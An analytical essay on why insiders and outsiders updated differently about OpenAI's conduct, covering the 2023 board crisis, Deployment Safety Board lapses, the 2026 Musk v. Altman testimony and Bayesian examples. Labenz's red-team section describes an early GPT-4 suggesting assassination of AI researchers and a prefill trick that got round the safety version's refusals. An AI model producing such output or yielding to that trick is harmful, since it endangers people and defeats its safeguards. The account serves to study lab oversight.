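# Why AI lab insiders and outsiders updated differently on the labs' conduct in 2023–2025

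## What it means for a revelation to be news or already priced in

Between 2023 and 2025, some employees and directors of the leading AI companies, most of them at OpenAI, lost confidence in how their own company would handle AI as it grew more powerful. Much of what changed their minds became public only months or years later, and people who read the same disclosure on the same day reacted very differently.

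In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team working on how to control AI systems much smarter than people, resigned and wrote that safety at the company had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *OpenAI Exodus* (Mowshowitz, 2024) collected the responses. The AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer wrote "Wow. This is huge", and said he thought this was the first time an OpenAI executive had publicly said that the company clearly put capabilities ahead of safety research. Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, praised Leike for "confirming what we already suspected/knew". Commentators at Lawfare, a publication on law and security, saw the departures as a sign that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) described the story as familiar from Meta and Google, where executives had also lost interest in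 such teams and gradually cut their funding.

Traders say news is "priced in" when the market already knew or expected it, so the share price barely moves when the news comes out. Likewise, a disclosure about a company's conduct can be priced in for one reader and shock another.

### OpenAI's two layers, and a safety board shared with Microsoft

A frontier lab is an organisation that develops frontier AI models. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines these as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the labs that matter most for 2023–2025.

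OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals or surpasses people across a wide range of mental tasks, benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the company added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for larger research and products, and the nonprofit has controlled it ever since. The nonprofit's board could therefore dismiss the chief executive of a commercial business. On 17 November 2023 it removed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Altman returned four days later, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes the dynamics behind the episode as still contested three years later.

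OpenAI's structure changed in October 2025, when the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became a public benefit corporation, which must advance a stated mission and consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. At that point the Foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. According to Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, a special "Class N" share lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its stake. Critics doubt how much the separation between the Foundation and the company means in practice. By the count in *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaigning page from autumn 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. But people who formed judgements in 2023 and 2024 were judging the older arrangement.

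The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) is a separate body that OpenAI runs jointly with Microsoft, its largest commercial partner. Microsoft described it in a paper for the UK government's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The two companies had agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or its later use in a product. Their teams gave the DSB a written account of how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks, with adversarial testing and outside evaluations where appropriate. The process began in 2021, well before any law required one, and Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through it.

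An outsider who read that paper in 2023 had some reason to feel reassured, but anyone who also knew how Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India had less. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which reported that Microsoft quietly tested the model on real users there through Bing in 2022, bypassing the DSB. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. If so, the episode is poor evidence about OpenAI's own caution, but better evidence that the DSB could not stop a partner from acting alone.

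### Insiders, connected outsiders and everyone else

An insider is someone who worked for a lab or sat on its board at the time in question. A connected outsider, usually a safety researcher, funder or specialist journalist, works elsewhere but hears privately from the lab's staff. The general public has only published information. A private signal is evidence that one person or group has and others lack.

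These are degrees of access, and who has more access can change from one fact to the next. A director is an insider with great formal power, but Schuett notes that non-executive directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and that executives may tell a board what they think it wants to hear. A researcher three levels down may know far more than a director about whether a safety team is getting what it needs, but nothing about what the chief executive told the board.

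Outsiders sometimes know about a lab's conduct before many of its staff do. OpenAI's exit paperwork required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and Kelsey Piper, the journalist who revealed the terms in May 2024, wrote that many people at OpenAI still did not know the details. The forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024) adds that Gwern, a pseudonymous independent writer, had probably been aware of the practice "for a while". That is one poster's impression, but it is plausible because some former employees had friends who wrote about AI professionally.

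Insiders also disagreed with one another. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months* quotes one insider describing trust as "collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one". The same article says that OpenAI's staff had largely backed Altman after his dismissal, and takes this as a sign that there was no widespread problem with his leadership. That inference depends on how much the staff knew, which varied from team to team.

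### How much a fact should move a belief

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how evidence ought to change a belief. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a hypothesis is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true, divided by how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Evidence with a ratio near 1 barely changes the probability of the hypothesis, while evidence with a ratio far below 1 counts heavily against it.

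The numbers in this example are invented. Everyone starts out 60% confident that the lab will put safety first when safety conflicts with its other goals, which is odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. An insider then learns that managers cut short a safety test to meet a launch date. Suppose this has a 10% chance of happening at a lab that would put safety first and a 60% chance at a lab that would not. The likelihood ratio is 1/6, so the new odds are 1.5 × 1/6 = 0.25 and the insider's probability falls to 0.25/1.25 = 20%. A year later a newspaper prints the story, and an outsider who gives it the same weight also goes from 60% to 20%.

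| Stage | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% |
| The insider learns the fact | 20% | 60% |
| The newspaper prints it | 20% | 20% |

The insider and the outsider start with the same estimate and neither reasons badly, yet for a year their estimates are 40 points apart. On the day of publication, the outsider is alarmed and the insider barely reacts. Someone who saw only those reactions might conclude that the insider did not care. Their later agreement at 20% does not count as two pieces of evidence, because both estimates rest on the same fact.

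The same arithmetic covers some messier real cases. Insiders often described their loss of trust as gradual. Three smaller facts, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.55 and independent of the others given the kind of lab it is, take the insider from 60% to 45%, then 31%, then 20%. Together they have almost exactly the same effect as the single large fact. An outsider who reads about all three in one article makes the whole update at once.

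Partial leaks make the outsider's estimate fall in stages. Suppose the insider resigns without giving details, and the outsider assigns the resignation a likelihood ratio of 1/2. The outsider's estimate drops to 43%. If the resignation was evidence only because of the cut-short test, the test's later publication lowers the estimate to the same 20% as without the resignation, but the fall that day is 23 points instead of 40. Daniel Kokotajlo gave outsiders this kind of advance notice when he left OpenAI in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence in how the company would behave around the time of AGI. Silence from staff can also be evidence, though its weight depends on whether they are free to talk.

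People also start with different levels of trust. Someone who joins a lab because they believe in it may start at 80% and drop to 40% after learning the same fact. They fall as many points as the outsider but end twice as high, so someone can lose a lot of trust in a lab and still trust it more than others do.

### Having known it and having expected it

The insider in the example already knew the fact, so they do not react to the newspaper. Someone who did not know it can be just as calm if the fact was likely whether or not the lab was trustworthy. Suppose a company breaks up a safety team after its leaders quit, and the chance of that is 0.80 if the lab is trustworthy and 0.95 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, so 60% confidence that the lab is trustworthy falls to about 56%. The Platformer writer's view of the OpenAI story comes close to this. If commercial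 pressure wears down safety teams at most technology companies, one more case is only weak evidence of how OpenAI differs from the rest.

Leahy's phrase "suspected/knew" covers both expectation and knowledge. The rest of the comment points more towards expectation, because Leahy argued from a general claim that profit-maximising companies could never have carried such a risk responsibly.

Claims to have expected something deserve a check, because they are easy to make afterwards. In the example just given, the company keeping the team going would have a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.05 = 4 and would raise 60% to 86%. If a person's beliefs are coherent, the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the original 60%. So a person who had really priced in the bad news should have been ready to be strongly reassured by its absence, but few commentators say this beforehand.

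A commenter on the forum post about the Sutskever and Leike resignations wrote that the departures had not raised their estimate of the probability of catastrophe, because OpenAI's alignment researchers had already been powerless to change the company's direction. Another reader had suspected the same but still counted the resignations as a significant negative update, and asked how anyone could have been sure. The commenter cited the company's eager commercialisation, its choice of research approach, the events of November 2023 and Altman's plans for a vast expansion of chip production. The commenter had inferred the researchers' weakness from public evidence rather than inside knowledge, and two careful people could draw that inference with different confidence.

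Someone who already had a low opinion of the lab can also look as if they knew the fact in advance. Someone who gives the lab only a 10% chance of putting safety first, then learns the fact with the ratio of 1/6, ends just under 2%. That is a drop of about eight points, compared with forty for the observer who started at 60%. But the odds shrank sixfold for both, so percentage points understate how much the pessimist learned.

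### Conduct and difficulty

Trust in a lab's conduct is a belief about people and incentives, such as whether managers keep promises when a launch is at stake or tell the board the truth. This is separate from how hard it is to get AI systems to do what people intend, which is known as the alignment problem. An insider may be better placed than an outsider to judge one but not the other.

Insiders can know much more than outsiders about a lab's conduct. Leike, for example, knew from the inside that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Insiders had a smaller advantage on alignment. Leike's resignation statement also listed his team's main results, which were published research that any outside specialist could study. Staff with early access to unreleased models learned sooner what those models could do, but in 2024 nobody had seen a control method succeed or fail on a system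 far more capable than people.

The two beliefs can also lead people to react differently to the same revelation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, answered Leike's call for urgency by saying that the field first needed some hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat, and that it was no wonder colleagues had wanted to marginalise the team. LeCun could accept everything Leike said about how OpenAI treated its safety researchers and still consider it a sensible use of resources. He disagreed with Leike about how urgent the problem was, so further revelations about the company's behaviour would not have settled the disagreement.

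### Dating a belief

One can tell whether a disclosure was news to someone by comparing what they believed before and after it, using dated records such as messages, forum posts, forecasts and resignations. Acts that require a sacrifice are especially informative. Kokotajlo, for example, gave up equity that he estimated at 85% or more of his family's net worth to avoid signing a promise not to criticise OpenAI, and he did so weeks before the public knew such promises existed.

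Forecasts show how much opinion changed, but not always why. Mowshowitz's round-up includes a forecast from the prediction site Metaculus that gave OpenAI a 3% chance of announcing a solution to the core problems of aligning superintelligence by mid-2027, "down 2% this week". If that means two percentage points, the probability had fallen by about two fifths. But the forecast depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as the company's conduct. A forecaster might have lowered the number because they distrusted the company, or because the people most likely to solve the problem had left.

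Later recollection is weaker evidence than a record made at the time, since people who know how a story ended tend to remember having seen it coming. For insiders it is often the only evidence, because confidentiality kept them from writing publicly at the time. Even a careful observer's recollection is hard to check. Mowshowitz wrote that if anyone had asked him a week earlier whose departures would be the worst sign for OpenAI, leaving aside Altman and the board, he would "definitely" have named Sutskever and Leike. That is easy to believe, since he had followed the company closely for years, but a post from the week before would be stronger evidence.

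## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023: what directors, executives and staff knew

When OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, the only reason it gave the public was his lack of candour, and it told employees little more. Details emerged over the next two and a half years as a former director gave interviews, reporters found documents and witnesses, and, in spring 2026, a jury in Oakland, California, heard sworn testimony in Musk v. Altman. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and supplied much of its early money, had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and the company of abandoning their charitable mission. Musk owned a competitor by then, and his lawyers had every reason to present Altman as a liar, while OpenAI's lawyers had as much reason to present the directors as amateurs.

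Six people sat on OpenAI's board in November 2023. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, took no part in the decision to remove Altman. The other four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and three directors who did not work there: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora. Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* that these four signed the document ending Altman's employment on 16 November and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

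### What the directors learned late

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In May 2024 Toner said in an interview that the board had learned of the launch on Twitter (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her testimony alone would not be strong evidence, but Toner, who has no such tie, had said the same thing two years earlier.

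It is less clear how much the silence reveals about Altman. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, which was weaker than the unreleased GPT-4, and OpenAI had presented it as a research preview. An honest chief executive who expected little public interest might not have thought to tell the board. Taken alone, the silence about the launch is therefore only weak evidence against his honesty, with a likelihood ratio not far below 1.

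Toner's complaint about safety procedures was more serious. *Ex-OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was briefly ousted as CEO* (2024) quotes her as saying that Altman gave the board inaccurate information "on multiple occasions" about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, so directors could not tell whether those processes worked. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, gives an example. Altman told the board that the Deployment Safety Board, the joint OpenAI–Microsoft review body, had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

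Altman also did not tell the directors about Microsoft's 2022 test of GPT-4 in India, which had bypassed the Deployment Safety Board (DSB). According to Hagey's March 2025 article in the Wall Street Journal, an employee stopped a director in a hallway after a long board meeting and told the director about the test. The public first heard of it in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described it to the New York Times. Microsoft at first denied that the test had involved GPT-4, then confirmed that it had.

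Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, told the jury that the model tested in India posed no great danger. AIChief reports that she cared about the precedent, because she wanted the company to have processes it followed reliably before the technology became more powerful. That seems the right way to judge the episode. Microsoft was responsible for the test, so the episode counts against Altman only because the board didn't know about it. The directors were the people meant to notice when a safety procedure failed.

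They also did not know that Altman personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund that invested in other companies under OpenAI's name. Toner said Altman was presenting himself at the time as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman answered that he did not benefit from the fund.

Toner conceded in the 2024 interview that Altman could always find an innocent-sounding explanation for any one case. She and the others relied on the number of cases, which is sound reasoning only to the extent that the innocent explanations are independent of one another. If Altman was simply careless about keeping the board informed, that one habit would explain the ChatGPT launch, the fund and the India test, and the three episodes together would be little more evidence of deception than one. Carelessness explains the false report about the DSB approvals less well, because he gave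 the board a wrong answer rather than leaving it uninformed. Either carelessness or deception is a problem for a board that depends on its chief executive for information, but deception gives it much more reason to worry about how he would behave with a dangerous model.

McCauley joined the board in November 2018 "cautiously optimistic" about a structure that she believed could resist pressure from investors. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that "repeated crisis events" had stemmed from Altman's behaviour, that senior staff had complained to the directors, and that the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what he told them.

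### A tester who knew GPT-4 better than a director did

Nathan Labenz's *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023) is an outsider's account of how little a director could know. Labenz ran a small company that used OpenAI's models, and in August 2022 OpenAI gave him early access to the model that became GPT-4. He found it so far ahead of anything public that he asked to join the "red team", a group of about 30 outside testers who looked for dangerous behaviour. He then spent two months testing the model, unpaid, for about 80 hours a week.

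The first version Labenz tested did whatever users asked. When he played an anti-AI extremist, it suggested assassinating AI researchers and named some. OpenAI then gave him a "safety" version and expected it to refuse such requests. He found that it refused when he only asked the question, but complied when he also wrote the first few words of its answer. He asked whether OpenAI had set any conditions for releasing the model, and what it would do if later models proved just as hard to control. The staff running the project told him they could not discuss it.

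Friends in AI safety advised Labenz to go to the board. In the fuller account published by 80,000 Hours, he expected to talk to a director almost as an equal. The director had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 and heard that it was good, but had never used it. They were "confident" they could get access if they wanted it. Labenz urged the director to try the model and to look into whether OpenAI's control methods were keeping pace with its capabilities.

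The director asked about Labenz's concerns, but the OpenAI team whose work he was criticising answered that he could not be trusted. By then another tester had told the team that Labenz was discussing GPT-4 with people outside the company, and they removed him from the project. The director wrote back to Labenz that he had been guilty of "indiscretions" and that they would handle the matter internally. So the director had formal power over the company but no independent way to check a report about its most important product.

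Labenz told this story publicly a year later, in the days after Altman's dismissal, and warned that retelling it to himself so often might have distorted his memory. The story also gives only his side, and the director may have done more afterwards than Labenz knew.

Labenz's own opinion of OpenAI had meanwhile gone up. He took the ChatGPT launch as a "major positive update", because OpenAI had released the weaker model first and its safeguards held up much better than those he had tested. The same launch alarmed the directors about Altman's candour, because nobody had told them about it, but their concern didn't contradict what Labenz had seen of the product. By November 2023 he thought the red-team project had shown him only a narrow, early slice of OpenAI's safety work, and he wrote that the company had earned a lot of his trust. He still complained that a prompt he had reported in 2022,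 which told the model to trick a person into giving away private information, had worked on every version of GPT-4 until the one released that month.

### Murati's complaints and the GPT-4 Turbo review

Murati worked directly with Altman every day, which none of the outside directors did. On 30 September 2022 she wrote down her criticisms in a document she apparently shared with him. According to Field, she wrote that constant panic was producing "chaos and churn", that staff kept having to change priorities, and that the company's main goal was to reach $100 million in revenue by any means. She asked Altman to bring his concerns to her first instead of letting her hear them from others.

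A year later, Altman and Murati disagreed about a matter more directly related to safety. OpenAI was preparing GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that it announced in November 2023, and Altman told Murati that the company's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the DSB. In the deposition that jurors watched in May 2026, Murati said she did not believe that statement was true. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, treated this as sworn evidence that Altman had lied to her about safety standards. Hagey had reported the dispute in 2025, adding that Murati checked with OpenAI's top lawyer, Jason Kwon, who said he had given no such advice.

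Musk's lawyers also contended that OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. The evidence for that claim is weaker. Even if Altman misreported the legal advice, the model could still have gone to the DSB. Sutskever, who had described the dispute in his memo to the directors, said under oath that he did not know whether it had. David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model proved safe. But his opinion was based on facts that Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume.

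Murati described her concerns about Altman as "completely management related", not as a dispute about safety. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes her as saying the issue was "Sam creating chaos". Her main complaint was that he told different people opposite things and undermined her in her job.

OpenAI's defenders can fairly cite this against anyone who says Altman was dismissed because of a dangerous model, but the facts Murati supplied could still bear on safety. A false statement about whether a model needs a safety review makes a chief technology officer's job harder, which is how Murati experienced it. To a director, it also means a safeguard depends on the word of the person it is supposed to restrain. Murati and the directors could agree on every detail of the incident and still disagree about whether it justified dismissing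 him.

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever had concluded that Altman should go long before outsiders, or most people at OpenAI, had any sign of it. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he testified under oath on 1 October 2025 that he had been considering Altman's removal for "at least a year" before November 2023. He would not call it planning, because it had not been feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after a series of departures in 2023.

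Press reports of the later trial made Sutskever sound more methodical than the deposition did. RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026) reports that he spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, while Wang (2026), in *Musk v. Altman live updates*, includes a report that he spent months. According to the deposition, the directors prompted the memo. Sutskever had been discussing his concerns with Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, and one or all of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots.

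Sutskever gave the independent directors a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

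Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. They included her own written review of Altman and text messages between Altman and Brockman. Screenshots were better evidence than a summary because the directors could read the original words. But they were still filtered evidence, meaning that others had the chance to hold some of it back before the directors saw it. Murati had chosen which messages to pass on, and Sutskever had then chosen which to include.

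Sutskever had no evidence for some of the memo's claims except Murati's word. He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman had once run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also wrote that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, which Murati had told him too, and he did not check with Brockman. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo, Sutskever said that it had not occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" what Murati told him.

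The section on GPT-4 Turbo had the heading "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB". Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon about it. When asked whether he knew if Altman had supported or opposed sending the model to the DSB, he said he had thought he knew at the time but realised in hindsight that he had not, because he had mistaken secondhand knowledge for knowledge. He added that he had since learned no facts that changed his view, but his standard of evidence had changed, and he now regarded secondhand knowledge as "an invitation for further investigation".

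Despite that admission, the memo has some value as evidence. Sutskever had seen some of what it described himself. He said, for instance, that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati's sworn testimony later supported what Sutskever had relayed from her about GPT-4 Turbo. In the memo, Sutskever also suggested colleagues the directors could talk to, including the research executive Bob McGrew. He did not know whether anyone had followed up on this, and he recalled no discussion of doing so. He thought the process had been rushed, and blamed the board's inexperience.

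Before the memo arrived, the directors had already learned of the India test and the false report of DSB approvals through other channels. Toner testified that what Sutskever and Murati told them had "materially advanced" worries the board already had. These accounts were not fully independent, because Sutskever's evidence and part of the directors' came from Murati. Sutskever was not an obvious ally of Toner's. He had spoken to her only occasionally in 2023, and after she published an article in October that he remembered as praising Anthropic, he discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board and at least once supported the idea.

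### How long the public waited

The table gives the disclosure lag for the main episodes, meaning the time between insiders learning a fact and the public learning it.

| What happened | Who knew | When it became public | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murati's written complaints, September 2022 | Murati and, apparently, Altman | Reported March 2024; text quoted May 2026 | 17 months; 43 for the text |
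| A director had not tried GPT-4, about October 2022 | The director and Labenz | November 2023 | About 13 months |
| ChatGPT launched without notice to the board, November 2022 | The directors, once it was out | May 2024 | 18 months |
| GPT-4 tested in India without DSB approval, late 2022 | Some staff, later the directors | June 2024 | About 18 months |
| Altman's statement about GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Murati, then Sutskever and the independent directors | March 2025; sworn testimony May 2026 | At least 16 months |
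| Sutskever's memo, autumn 2023 | Sutskever, the independent directors and probably Murati | March 2025; quoted from autumn 2025 | At least 16 months |

People kept these facts private for different reasons. Labenz stayed silent for a year partly because he did not want to damage his company's relationship with OpenAI. Sutskever feared leaks. The directors' silence is harder to understand, because they had an urgent reason to explain themselves in November 2023. Toner gave an interview that December and accused the company of an "intimidation tactic" to make her bring Altman back (Fortune, 2023), but she did not give her account of ChatGPT and the startup fund until five months later. Much of the rest might have stayed private without Musk's lawsuit, which forced people to testify under oath.

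### The staff letter

Within days of the dismissal, more than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. A June 2026 Bloomberg report, summarised in Chinese in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), puts the staff at about 770 and the signatories at more than 700. By either count, more than nine in ten employees signed. OpenAI has treated this as a vote of confidence. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, replied to Toner's May 2024 interview in part by saying that over 95% of employees had asked for Altman's return.

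The signatories had seen very little of the evidence. The board told staff on the Sunday that Altman's lack of transparency had prevented it from supervising the company, but it gave no examples. At one meeting, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the dismissal or resign, and said they would quit otherwise. McCauley testified that the directors were meanwhile hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Probably more than half of the signatories had also joined after the ChatGPT launch and the India test, since Labenz put the staff at a couple of hundred in 2022.

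Murati did know the directors' reasons, and her name came first on the letter. In text messages shown at the trial, she told Altman on the Sunday night that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons", and that she hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could help undo the decision. Toner complained that Murati never told her own team how much her conversations with the board had contributed to the decision. She "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow", Toner said, "and she didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati's explanation was that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". She had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive despite her criticisms, and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification.

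Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for investors led by Thrive Capital to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. Their jobs were more secure because Nadella had offered to hire everyone, so their threat to leave was credible and signing it carried little risk. Employees who didn't join in also stood out, since hundreds of their colleagues publicly posted hearts for Altman, and many added that OpenAI was nothing without its people.

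Campbell signed for a different reason. She told the jury she had feared that, without Altman, OpenAI's staff would end up at Microsoft, which she thought even less likely to take AI safety seriously. She thought his return was the best way to keep OpenAI from disintegrating. Afterwards, she worried that the new directors lacked the safety experience of those they had replaced.

Sutskever signed too, within four days of voting to dismiss Altman. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) report in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* that he said he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. He had expected employees not to feel strongly either way about the dismissal, seriously misjudging people he had worked with for years. In one meeting, he recalled, executives told the directors that OpenAI would collapse without Altman and that this would contradict its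 mission, and Toner replied that it could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever's own answer was that it "definitely" would not be. He was also unhappy about a brief proposal that weekend to merge OpenAI with Anthropic under Anthropic's leadership, which the other directors liked much more.

His shares may also have mattered to him, though he said under oath that he had not worried about losing them. In May 2026 he valued them at about $7 billion. Nothing in his testimony suggests that he signed because he had come to believe Altman.

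How much the letter shows about employees' trust in Altman depends on how many would have signed without trusting him. Suppose, hypothetically, that 98% of employees who trusted him signed, as did 90% of those who distrusted him. The likelihood ratio of a signature is then 0.98/0.90, or about 1.09, so a signature raises the probability that an employee trusted him from 50% to only 52%. A refusal has a ratio of 0.02/0.10, or 0.2, and lowers the probability from 50% to 17%. On these numbers, each of the few who declined, such as the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, revealed more about their opinion of Altman than each of the hundreds who signed.

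The gap between 98% and 90% is a guess. If many distrustful employees would have refused to sign, the letter is a much stronger endorsement. Campbell and Sutskever both signed without much trust, though they are only two people. The near-unanimity is consistent with a staff that mostly wanted the company to survive.

It also fits what Jacob Hilton, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote about his colleagues in an August 2022 forum post, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*. He had no survey data, but his impression was that only a minority of employees would name reducing existential risk from AI as their main reason for joining. Many more would name reducing risks of some kind, or the broader ideals in OpenAI's charter. He thought concern about existential risk was more common among people in safety roles, and that some employees had acquired it after joining. If he was right, most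 of the staff had not joined mainly to reduce the danger that worried some of the directors, and they could have learned everything in Sutskever's memo and still thought it a bad reason to risk the company.

Staff support for Altman is therefore not enough to infer, as The Decoder did, that there was no widespread problem with his leadership. Still, Sutskever had expected employees to be indifferent to Altman's firing, and they revolted instead. Their letter is evidence against the strong claim that OpenAI's employees in general had privately lost faith in Altman by November 2023 and were waiting for someone to act.

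### Altman's answers, the WilmerHale review and the verdict

Altman denied the central charge when he testified on 12 May 2026, saying "I was not trying to deceive the board" and attributing the disputes to "misunderstandings". He called himself an honest and trustworthy businessperson and said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations. He also called his removal an "incredible betrayal" and criticised how the directors had handled it. When Musk's lawyer said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

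"Misunderstandings" could explain the ChatGPT launch, and perhaps the startup fund if Altman thought of his ownership as a formality. It is a less convincing explanation for the GPT-4 Turbo dispute, where he attributed specific advice to lawyers. If Hagey's account of what Kwon told Murati is right, Altman either misheard the advice or invented it.

Since March 2024, OpenAI had relied on a review that Taylor and Larry Summers, two of the directors who joined after the crisis, had commissioned from the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI published a summary instead of a full report. WilmerHale found that the old board had dismissed Altman because its relationship with him had broken down and it no longer trusted him, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's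 conduct had not required them to remove him. They had moved quickly, according to the firm, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

OpenAI's summary of the review matches the sworn evidence better than either side's slogans do. Sutskever agreed that the board's process was rushed. Toner told the court that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and nobody testified that the directors had dismissed him to stop a particular dangerous product. But the summary can leave the mistaken impression that safety had nothing to do with the dismissal, when several of the statements the directors had stopped believing were about safety procedures. The investigators had interviewed Sutskever for the review, and he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but he said he had been too removed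 from the review to judge its integrity.

The jury found for OpenAI and Altman on Monday 18 May 2026, within two hours of beginning deliberations. It accepted their defence that Musk had known about the plans for a for-profit business and had sued only after the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, had passed. Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The verdict did not settle whether Altman had misled his board, although some readers took it as clearing him of the directors' accusations. Musk's claims were about what OpenAI owed to its charitable purpose and to him as a donor of $38 million. The question of whether Altman had misled the board came up only as evidence of his character and of how OpenAI was run.

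## Daniel Kokotajlo at OpenAI, 2022–2024

Daniel Kokotajlo was a researcher at OpenAI when the directors dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he had no inside information about the dismissal. He resigned five months later. Unlike most people who left, he had written publicly about AI risk before he joined and while he worked there, so readers can compare his later account of losing trust with what he wrote at the time.

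### Worried about AI, hopeful about OpenAI

Kokotajlo was a philosophy PhD student, then worked at AI Impacts and the Center on Long-Term Risk, two organisations that study the future and dangers of AI, according to his profile on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI hired him in 2022 as a governance researcher and asked him to forecast AI progress. In an earlier job, he had predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050, but he brought the date closer after seeing how quickly AI was improving, according to a New York Times story of 4 June 2024, which NZ Herald republished.

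Kokotajlo had made most of this change before he joined OpenAI. In December 2021 he commented on *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a discussion of a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. He gave a 50% chance that AI systems capable of advanced planning and strategy would exist by 2030, while Carlsmith gave 20%. Kokotajlo based his estimate on published trends, mainly the steady improvement of language models as developers made them larger. He also thought the danger was somewhat greater than the figure he got by multiplying his probabilities for the six steps of Carlsmith's argument.

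In May 2024 Kokotajlo said he had joined OpenAI with "substantial hope" that it would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI. In a later interview he recalled that in 2022 his colleagues, including the leadership, generally expected the company to pause once its systems could nearly automate AI research. They wanted a big enough lead over competitors to make a pause possible.

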